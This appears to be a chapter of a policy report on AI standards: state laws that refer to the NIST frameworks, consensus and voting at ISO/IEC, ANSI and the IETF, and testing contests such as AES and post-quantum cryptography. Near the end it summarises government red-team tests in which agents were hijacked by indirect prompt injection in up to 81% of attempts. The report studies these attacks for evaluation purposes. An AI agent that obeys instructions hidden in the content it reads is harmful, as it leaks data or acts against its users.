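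Government can also bind its suppliers to voluntary standards through contracts. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft-law standards can promote responsible buying of AI systems. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts already makes companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171 on cybersecurity. A supplier that misstates its security can be sued for defrauding the government. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

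The Pentagon's clause refers to a catalogue of specific security requirements rather than the Cybersecurity Framework, probably because a contracting officer needs requirements that a supplier can clearly meet or fail to meet. An agency buying AI agents on similar terms would also need such requirements.

### State laws that reward compliance

Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the best-known example in cybersecurity. It gives a business a defence against lawsuits that blame a data breach on poor security if its security programme reasonably conforms to the Cybersecurity Framework or one of several other named standards.

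Texas has a much narrower version for AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of practices, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the state attorney general can sue under it.

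The Texas defence protects a company only if it discovers its own violation, so following a risk management framework is not enough by itself. A company that discovers the violation through complaints from others, testing, or following state agencies' guidelines doesn't need to have followed any framework. A company that discovers it through an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework.

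The state also can't sue if a company fixes a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice. The defence probably helps most when a company's internal review finds a violation it can't fix, since the penalty for an uncurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000.

Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without any vote in Texas. People who comment on a NIST draft may therefore be helping to write state law, perhaps unknowingly. A Texas court may also have to decide whether a company "substantially complies" with a document that sets no threshold for compliance.

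Colorado adopted a stronger link to NIST in 2024 and has since dropped it. Its original AI Act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that found and fixed a violation had a defence if they otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The act named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to the wording reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher. The legislature delayed the law until 30 June 2026 and replaced it before then. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

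The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a court challenge by xAI could delay it. The law does not mention NIST and contains no defence for following a framework. Companies must tell people when they use AI in important decisions about them, such as hiring or lending. After an unfavourable decision, companies must explain the AI's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Developers and users of these systems must also keep compliance records for at least three years.

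Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. The firm advises businesses, which mostly wanted the change, but its reasoning is sound. A duty to use "reasonable care" is vague, so a defence that refers to NIST's text helps a company know what will be enough. A duty to send a letter within 30 days is clear without one. Still, any company that built its Colorado compliance around the AI RMF has lost the legal benefit of doing so, although the framework hasn't changed.

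### Courts, insurers and private contracts

A voluntary text can also matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether someone took reasonable care. Courts have long treated common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't always accept it as enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

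By the same reasoning, a company that ignored NIST's guidance would give the other side in a lawsuit a useful argument, and one that followed it could still lose. This is only an analogy, because the *Hooper* court was judging the use of a device, not compliance with a published framework that its writers called voluntary.

A 2022 case gives some support to Marchant's point that insurers can enforce standards. Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but Travelers alleged that it protected only its firewall that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Many companies can legally ignore the standard advice to use multi-factor authentication, but this one lost its insurance over it. However, the insurer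 had asked about one specific control, so the case doesn't show that insurers enforce entire frameworks.

Private contracts can bind firms more thoroughly. The large card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and shops agree to follow it in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. No federal law requires this, but a shop that ignores the standard may face penalties from its bank or lose the ability to take cards. A large cloud provider or payment network could also write a standard for AI agents into its contracts before any law requires one.

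Colorado's new act voids any contract clause that shifts a company's liability for its own part in unlawful AI discrimination to another company. But a developer is liable for such discrimination only when customers use its system in a way it intended, advertised or contracted for, so the contract's wording will still matter a great deal.

### How the EU Code gained force

The Code of Practice is the clearest case of a voluntary text acquiring legal weight, because the EU planned it that way. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of EU member states, endorsed it on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, but the European Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show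 that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Code serves as a way to show compliance until harmonised standards are ready.

The AI Office had no power to enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The EU's recent AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

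The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Unlike NIST's requests, these come from a regulator that can fine the companies it questions. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). With so few people, the office will probably have to rely heavily on what companies write about themselves, and vague commitments such as a healthy risk culture will be the hardest to check.

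## How does a standards committee reach agreement, and how long does it take?

Committees write most technical standards, and they usually take longer than the teams that drafted the NIST frameworks and the EU Code. NIST staff could publish a text once they were satisfied with it, but a committee's members first have to agree. ISO and IEC mostly determine agreement by counting countries' votes. ANSI checks that a committee followed a fair procedure, and an IETF chair decides whether the group has answered each objection.

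### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC run their committees under a joint rulebook, the Directives. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO (2026), and replaced several sets of rules, including a separate supplement for the joint committee that covers AI. National bodies that join a committee as *P-members* take an active part in its work, while *O-members* mainly follow it. Under the Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) published in July, a standard goes through these stages:

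| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members study a subject that may not be ready for a standard | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must commit experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | No separate limit |
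| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text, with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval stage. If every draft passes at the first attempt, the comment and voting periods before publication add up to 38 weeks. Writing, meeting and arguing take up the rest of the time and can last for years. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) reports that IEC standards took 87 months on average in 1991, or more than seven years.

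ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. They also cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit. The 36 months begin when the committee accepts the proposal and exclude time when laboratories are testing the draft's methods. Under these rules, a subject that spent two years in the preliminary stage could be under discussion for more than six years before its final vote.

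Committees also have quicker options for subjects that are still changing. A *Technical Specification* needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members who vote in an eight-week ballot. A *Publicly Available Specification*, used for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority, but ISO or IEC must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. Committees may publish competing specifications of either kind on the same subject, so they don't have to choose one approach while the technology is still developing.

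### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or votes against that lack technical comments. The same rules apply to the final vote.

Suppose a committee has 30 P-members and no other country votes. Eighteen vote yes, seven vote no and five abstain. Abstentions aren't counted, so the total is 25 votes. The yes votes are 72% of that total, which is more than the required two-thirds, but the draft still fails because the no votes are 28%, which is over the one-quarter limit.

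The draft would have passed if three of the five abstainers had voted yes, because the seven opponents would then have been exactly 25% of 28 votes. It would also have passed if one of the seven had given no technical reasons, because six opponents out of 24 is again exactly 25%. So a dispute about whether a comment is technical can decide the result. When a comment isn't clearly technical, the committee's secretary has to contact the country concerned, and ISO's or IEC's technical management board decides if they can't agree.

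The two-thirds test made no difference in this example, because when only P-members vote, a draft with at most a quarter of the votes against it must have at least three-quarters in favour. The test matters when other countries also vote, because it stops countries that do none of the drafting from pushing a standard through over the objections of those that do. Suppose 16 P-members vote yes and nine vote no, and 15 other countries vote yes. Only nine of the 40 votes (22.5%) are against, but just 64% of the P-members are in favour, so the draft fails.

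After a failed vote, the committee can revise the draft for another eight-week vote, return it to the committee stage, turn it into a Technical Specification or cancel the project. It has to respond to every comment, much as an agency has to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. In the first example, if one country switched from no to yes, the opposition would fall to 24%. The committee would probably look for the easiest objection to satisfy, which may not be the most important.

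### Agreement without a count

Before the enquiry vote, the chair must judge whether the committee has reached consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and other committee leaders decide which opposition counts as sustained and which interests are important. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but the Directives state that they have no veto. If the chair is unsure about consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough.

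ANSI leaves voting to the groups it accredits but sets the conditions for it in its *Essential Requirements*, whose 2025 edition still applies, according to ANSI (2026). It calls the central principle *due process*, which training slides from ANSI (2023) explain as the right of anyone with a direct and material interest to state a position with reasons, have the group consider it, and appeal. A group must also be open to those people, keep a balance of interests, and prevent any one interest from dominating. ANSI (2025) also requires the group to promptly consider written objections, including those from outsiders who respond to its public notices, and to document its evidence of consensus.

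ANSI's definition of consensus requires more than a simple majority of the affected interests, but "not necessarily unanimity", according to *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), a study of the IETF.

These safeguards protect the procedure more than the result. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, a guide to how the Laser Institute of America makes its safety standards, explains that ANSI approves a group's process for developing a standard, not the standard's content. An objector can appeal to the group and then to ANSI, but only on procedural grounds. A group can therefore keep a standard with engineering errors if it followed the procedure. Federal bodies can also develop standards this way. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) sets out the rules its information technology laboratory follows to do so under ANSI's requirements.

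### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no formal membership, so it would be hard to decide who gets a vote. Its motto, which the engineer Dave Clark coined in 1992, is "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that working software carries more weight than a design on paper.

The IETF's basic procedure goes back to RFC 2026, published in 1996, and Simcoe describes how it works in practice. Anyone can post a proposal, known as an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. A working group debates it by email and at meetings three times a year. When the chair thinks the group has reached rough consensus, the chair asks for final objections and sends the draft to a steering group of about 20 experienced participants. The steering group reviews it, asks the whole IETF for objections and, if satisfied, publishes it as a Proposed Standard.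 The IETF can raise the standard's status once many people have built and deployed it.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how chairs should judge rough consensus. Suppose 100 participants want to publish a protocol, but five others point out that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers their objection, there is no rough consensus, however many people support the protocol.

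A chair may also find rough consensus when most people object. In Resnick's example, five active experts agree on a well-tested algorithm, but a sixth prefers one that runs better on his company's hardware. The group discusses his proposal and decides that a new algorithm is too risky. He then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to write in supporting him. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair can still find rough consensus for the original algorithm because the group has answered the only objection.

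This makes the IETF fairly resistant to the floods of comments that trouble agencies, although a chatbot could now write a plausible technical reply for each of the 100 recruits.

Chairs sometimes ask people in a meeting to hum for or against an option. A hum shows roughly where opinion lies without producing numbers that people might mistake for a vote. Resnick wants chairs to use it to start a discussion, for instance by asking the quieter side what is wrong with the popular choice. He also warns against trades in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because the group then publishes both proposals with their flaws.

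Resnick wrote his document partly because he thought the IETF was drifting towards majority rule, so it is better evidence of the IETF's principles than of how its chairs usually behave. The method also relies heavily on the chair, who can misunderstand an objection and dismiss it, and the objector then has to appeal. Unlike an appeal to ANSI, this appeal can be about a technical error. ISO's vote depends less on the chair, but a country's no vote counts the same whether its reason is good or weak.

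### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Simcoe's 2012 study in the *American Economic Review* is the best evidence on what makes committees slow. It covers proposals to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from an academic network to a commercial one and the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% to more than 80%. Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to last revision.

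A simple comparison of commercial and academic working groups could mislead, because companies may be drawn to harder technical problems, which would take longer anyway. As a control, Simcoe therefore used the informational and experimental documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse. They go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder technology caused the delays, both kinds of document should slow down together.

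Standards took 7.8 days longer for each extra percentage point of private-sector participants, after allowing for the effect on the other papers. A 30-point rise would add 234 days, about eight months. The effect was larger for protocols close to the applications people use, where technology changed faster and protocols for AI agents would also sit. Drafts by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, and Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

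Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the email addresses on each group's mailing list. This measure is crude because an engineer with a company address may have no product to defend. Authors could also have moved a contested proposal out of the standards track, which would distort the comparison. To check for this, he counted formal requirement words such as "must" in each first draft as a sign of its authors' original intent. The result is fairly convincing for the IETF in those years, but it doesn't establish that ISO committees or today's AI groups slow down by the same amount.

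### Standard-setting as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe use a model to explain such delays. In it, two companies each want their own proposal to become the standard. Each knows the quality, *q*, of its own proposal but not of its rival's. If a proposal of quality *q* wins, its sponsor gains *Wq* and the other company gains *Lq*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Neither can pay the other to give in, and they can't combine the proposals. Both keep arguing until one concedes.

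A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and the better proposal wins. The price is delay, which depends on how much more the winner gains. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. When the company with the weaker proposal, of quality *q*, finally concedes, the share of the standard's value that survives the wait is

[*K*(*q*)/*μ*]<sup>*v*</sup>,

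where *μ* is the average quality of proposals and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as *q*.

If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula becomes (1 − *q*²)<sup>*v*</sup>. If the winner gains twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1. A weaker proposal of quality 0.3 then leads to a short argument that wastes 9% of the value, while one of quality 0.9 leads to a long argument that wastes 81%. In the second case the better proposal can be at most 0.1 better, so the longest arguments come when the choice matters least.

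In that situation the committee might do better to toss a coin at the start. Under the same assumptions, a coin toss gives an average quality of 0.50 with no delay. The war of attrition gives 0.67 if the winner and loser gain equally, 0.53 if the winner gains twice as much, and 0.46 if it gains three times as much. So arguing is worthwhile only when the stakes are modest.

Farrell and Simcoe find that combining argument with random choice can work better than either alone. The companies argue for a while, which weeds out weak proposals, and then a neutral party picks at random from those left. The neutral party could be a large customer or a government agency that will choose by a certain date unless industry agrees first. ISO's 36-month limit is a weaker threat because members can propose a project again after ISO cancels it and carry on arguing.

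Committees also reach agreement faster when their members have less of a vested interest in the outcome. ISO and IEC ask the owner of any patent that a standard needs to license it on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and a committee normally can't include the patented technology without that promise. A company whose technology is chosen then earns less from its rivals, so it has less reason to hold out for its own technology.

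Real committees compromise, for example by allowing optional features for each vendor, so they get less stuck than the model predicts. The model also assumes that both companies prefer any standard to none. That is reasonable for a network protocol, which is useless until everyone adopts the same one, but less so for a standard that comes with legal duties.

### The EU AI Act's missing standards

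The AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards committees. It requires software that ranks job applicants to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't give a number or a test. A harmonised standard would specify how the software's maker should measure accuracy and what to record. If the Commission has cited the standard, a maker who follows it is presumed to meet the accuracy requirement (the *presumption of conformity*), and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Makers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show that they comply in some other way.

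The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published. The standards were due in April 2025. The committees missed that deadline, and in June the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed that one too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies faced meeting them without knowing what would be enough to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the dates through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU's Council had given its final approval by the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation lists the late standards as one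 reason for the change.

Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. She thinks the main problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later date doesn't fix this. People who support those duties could also object to the delay, because job and loan applicants have to wait longer for protection.

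CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request and 18 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its AI systems. The European Parliament's timeline, last updated on 21 October, lists the publication but not a citation in the Official Journal, which a standard needs to give a presumption of conformity. The other standards were still in development. Companies need time to adapt to them before December 2027, so the committees have less than a year to finish for the standards to be much use by then.

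Postponing the law because its standards are late may also weaken the pressure on the committees to finish. In Farrell and Simcoe's model both sides lose by waiting, but a company that would rather avoid the legal duties gains from each month without a standard if legislators keep moving the date. The timeline doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, and the first standards for a new law on a new technology would be slow to write anyway.

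The Commission can pressure the standards bodies to agree. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it can write "common specifications" itself if they fail to deliver on time, and following these also brings a presumption of conformity. This makes the Commission much like the neutral party in the model, since its power to impose its own text gives the committee a reason to agree first. But the Commission would need technical staff to write that text, and it asked the committees partly because they have the experts.

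Outsiders can't easily see why the work has taken so long. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Outsiders also need that openness to judge whether participating companies have too much influence.

Standards for general-purpose models are further away. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested them. It points companies to the Code of Practice, which can't give them the presumption of conformity. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as the first high-risk standard, the standards would be ready in mid-2030.

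### Starting from a zero draft

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to shorten the work by giving committees preliminary texts, called *zero drafts*, to start from. NIST staff write each draft using suggestions from anyone interested and offer it to a standards body, whose committee revises it and decides on it under its usual rules. By September 2025 NIST had published outlines for two zero drafts, one on testing and evaluating AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. These outlines are not evidence that the method saves time. Better evidence would be a committee that started from a NIST text and finished well before similar committees that started from nothing.

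Zero drafts fit easily into ISO's procedure. Any national body can propose a new standard, and whoever proposes one is already supposed to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. A good zero draft could save months in the preparatory stage, when experts would otherwise start from scratch, but it can't shorten the 38 weeks of comments and votes.

A zero draft would also do little about the delays Simcoe found if companies already have competing products, because they would argue over NIST's text just as they would over a rival's. The best time for a zero draft is therefore early, before companies have built much that they would have to change. But at that stage NIST knows less about what the standard should contain, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

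NIST sells no AI products, which makes it a more neutral author than most committee members. But Wallsten and Oh Lam's warning about defaults applies here too, because the committee will need a reason to change what NIST has written. Writing to NIST costs much less than sending an engineer to committee meetings for three years, so small organisations may have more influence over a zero draft than over the finished standard, if they know the outline is open for comment.

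## When can testing settle what committees argue about?

Committees can argue for years because nobody can prove that one design is better than another. For some technical choices, a standards body can replace much of the argument with a test. It publishes its criteria, invites anyone to submit a design, and gives outsiders time to try to break the submissions. The IETF's preference for running code is a weaker form of this. NIST has taken the idea furthest, in cryptography.

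### The Advanced Encryption Standard

In the 1990s US agencies protected much of their unclassified data with a cipher from the 1970s. A *cipher* scrambles data with a secret key, and this one's keys were short enough that a computer could by then try them all. NIST announced in January 1997 that it would choose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST took comments on the selection criteria and held a workshop about them before issuing its formal call for designs in September 1997. The call required each design to be public, free of royalties worldwide and able to support three key lengths. Security would count most, followed by efficiency (such as speed and memory use) and practical qualities such as simplicity. Companies could still lobby over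 the criteria, but only before they knew how their rivals' designs would perform.

In August 1998, NIST announced 15 candidates from teams in 12 countries. Cryptographers around the world tried to break them, and a year later NIST cut the list to five, including designs from IBM and RSA Laboratories. The second round drew 136 sets of public comments, about a seventh as many as NIST's request on AI agents. But they included research papers with calculations that other cryptographers could repeat, which few of the agent filings did. NIST's staff also measured the candidates' speed.

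In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the final standard in November 2001, just under five years after the first announcement. NIST, a US agency, had chosen their work over that of two well-known American companies, which suggests that a sponsor's size mattered less here than in most rulemaking.

NIST didn't decide from the tests alone. It considered giving each candidate a numerical score but rejected the idea, because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria and many of the criteria were partly subjective. It also had to decide whether to standardise one algorithm or several, which no experiment could have settled. Several would leave a spare if one failed, but companies would have to build and license them all. Judging partly by a show of hands, most people at the last conference favoured one, and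 NIST agreed.

### Post-quantum cryptography

NIST's next big contest was for *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open line, and also provides digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The usual methods depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted data today and decrypt it later. NIST therefore asked for *post-quantum* methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones.

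*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) covers the early rounds, and *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) covers the later ones.

| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announcement, January 1997 | Call for candidates, December 2016 |
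| Accepted candidates | 15 | 69 of 82 submissions |
| After the first cut | 5 (August 1999) | 26 (January 2019) |
| After the second cut | 1 chosen (October 2000) | 15 (July 2020) |
| After the third cut | None needed | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study (July 2022) |
| Final standards | 1 (November 2001) | 3 (August 2024) |
| Time taken | Just under 5 years | 7 years 8 months |

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, had survived three rounds and was one of the four candidates that NIST kept for more study. On 30 July 2022, weeks after NIST's announcement, a user called Doge Protocol told NIST's public forum about a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru (Doge Protocol, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Their program had recovered a secret key from SIKE's weakest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The stronger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours (Sutherland,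 *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, 2022). In the published paper, the time for the weakest version was down to about ten minutes (Castryck and Decru, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 2023).

SIKE's designers acknowledged the break and advised people to stop using the scheme, and NIST removed it from consideration. Anyone who doubted the result could run the program, whereas a committee could have argued over SIKE for months while its sponsors recruited supporters. NIST had not yet standardised SIKE, so there was no large installed base to replace.

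Testing can take longer than a standards schedule allows. SIKE was broken four years and eight months after the deadline for submissions. If NIST had kept to ISO's 36-month limit from that deadline, it would have finished in late 2020, when SIKE was still a candidate. Rainbow, which NIST had rated higher as one of seven finalists, was also broken in 2022. A successful attack can prove that a design is bad, but years without one only make it more likely that the design is good.

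NIST responded to this uncertainty by looking for backup algorithms, which it had declined to do for AES. Its main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup that relies on different mathematics, so that one discovery would be less likely to break both.

HQC's closest rival was BIKE. HQC decrypted five to seven times faster, but its encrypted messages were about three times larger, and NIST couldn't tell from these measurements alone which was better. It chose HQC because cryptographers had a better understanding of how often HQC fails to decrypt a genuine message, and attackers can sometimes exploit such failures. A fourth candidate, Classic McEliece, remained unbroken, but NIST doubted that many people would use it because its smallest public key is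 more than 100 times the size of HQC's. ISO was already considering a standard for Classic McEliece, so NIST decided to wait for ISO rather than risk two incompatible versions.

### When the attackers improve

AI has made attackers stronger since NIST ran these contests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover keys from a small version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK is one of nine signature methods still in a further NIST contest, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. The small version exists only as a challenge for attackers, so HAWK remains a candidate.

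The same model made one attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, and it works only against a weakened version of AES that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. AES has held up rather well after 25 years of attempts to break it.

In late November Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack two of the 2024 standards, ML-KEM and the signature method ML-DSA. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, which is far too many to be practical, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). However, the panel expects researchers to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

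Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the two companies are keeping their methods secret. This is reasonable when banks and websites still use the affected systems, but it prevents other cryptographers from repeating the work or building on it. NIST's contests avoided this conflict because hardly anyone depended on the candidates yet, so researchers could publish every attack. Openness also makes it harder to hide a deliberate flaw, such as the one many cryptographers believe the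 US National Security Agency put in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised.

### Face recognition: scores without a winner

Unlike NIST's cipher contests, its Face Recognition Vendor Test, which began in 2000, has no winner, and since 2017 it has had no end date. Developers can send NIST their software at any time of year. NIST runs it on millions of photos that the developers never see, from sources such as visa applications and police mugshots, and publishes each developer's error rates by name. In 2023 NIST split the programme in two and renamed it, but kept the same method.

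The public scores have revealed at least three things that a fixed standard would probably have missed:

- **Rapid improvement.** In 2018 NIST reported that about 0.2% of searches failed with the best software, against 4% in 2014. A standard that set the 2014 result as its pass mark would have been 20 times too lenient four years later.
- **Unequal errors.** In 2019 NIST compared 189 programs from 99 developers. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. The gap varied a lot between programs, and some from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. A single average score would have hidden all of this.
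- **New conditions.** In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, NIST added digital masks to its photos. The best of 89 programs then failed to match between 5% and 50% of people. Later that year NIST found that some newer programs coped much better.

NIST doesn't set a pass mark, so an airport can decide how many travellers it is willing to stop wrongly. The program a developer submits for testing may differ from the product it sells, and accuracy on photos taken at a border desk is a poor guide to accuracy on blurry images from a street camera. An error rate also can't settle whether the police should scan a crowd at all.

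### What makes a test decisive

These cases suggest four conditions under which testing can replace argument.

1. **A measurable goal.** Anyone can check whether an attack recovers a key or whether software matched the wrong face.
2. **A stable threat.** Attackers may get cleverer, but the testers must know what they are trying to do. Someone attacking a cipher has wanted the same things for decades, namely to read a message or forge one.
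3. **Independent testers.** People other than the designer must do the testing, and ideally gain from finding faults. Rival teams had every reason to attack each other's ciphers, and academics build careers on such attacks.
4. **No tuning to the test.** A cipher's designer can't prepare only for a known set of attacks, because outsiders invent new ones after the design is public. In face recognition NIST gets a similar effect by keeping its photos secret.

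The conditions don't have to hold perfectly. Quantum computers and AI have both made attackers more capable, and NIST responded by running its contests for longer and keeping backups. But if a goal can't be measured, as with many questions about what an agent should be allowed to do, more testing time won't help.

### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

Some goals for agents are easy to measure. To test for *agent hijacking* by indirect prompt injection, for example, a tester can record whether the agent obeyed hidden instructions. Staff at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published such a test in January 2025. They tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as handling email and banking.

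The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that the staff developed with a specialist team from the UK's counterpart institute succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. The first figure alone would have made the agent look fairly safe, but it mostly reflected the age of the attacks. The model is now two years old, so these results are better evidence about the test than about today's agents.

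The staff also tried each attack 25 times, because an attacker can usually try again. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 would have been close to 100%. It reached only 80% because the agent resisted some harmful tasks nearly every time and gave in easily on others. A buyer needs to know which tasks the agent gives in on, and the average doesn't show that.

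The threat to AI agents is much less stable than the threat to a cipher. An attacker may want an agent to leak a file, send money or delete records, and each new tool gives the agent another way to do harm. A one-off contest would soon be out of date. Ongoing tests like those for face recognition suit agents better, provided that testers keep adding attacks.

Reliability needs separate tests. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers repeated each task five times, reworded instructions, introduced faults and asked the agents how confident they were. They wanted to know whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

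Between early 2024 and late 2025 the models became steadily more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, because they had more ways to approach a task. Of two models with the same accuracy, one might fail on the same few tasks every time, which an operator can work around, while the other might fail on different tasks in each run. These findings are useful and would not show up in an ordinary accuracy score, though the newest of these models is now about a year old.

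Showing that an agent is reliable enough to work alone is much harder than showing that it is unreliable. If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/*p* successes in a row.

| What the tester wants to show | Tasks needed with no failures |
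|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable | About 30 |
| At least 99.9% reliable | About 3,000 |
| At least 99.999% reliable | About 300,000 |

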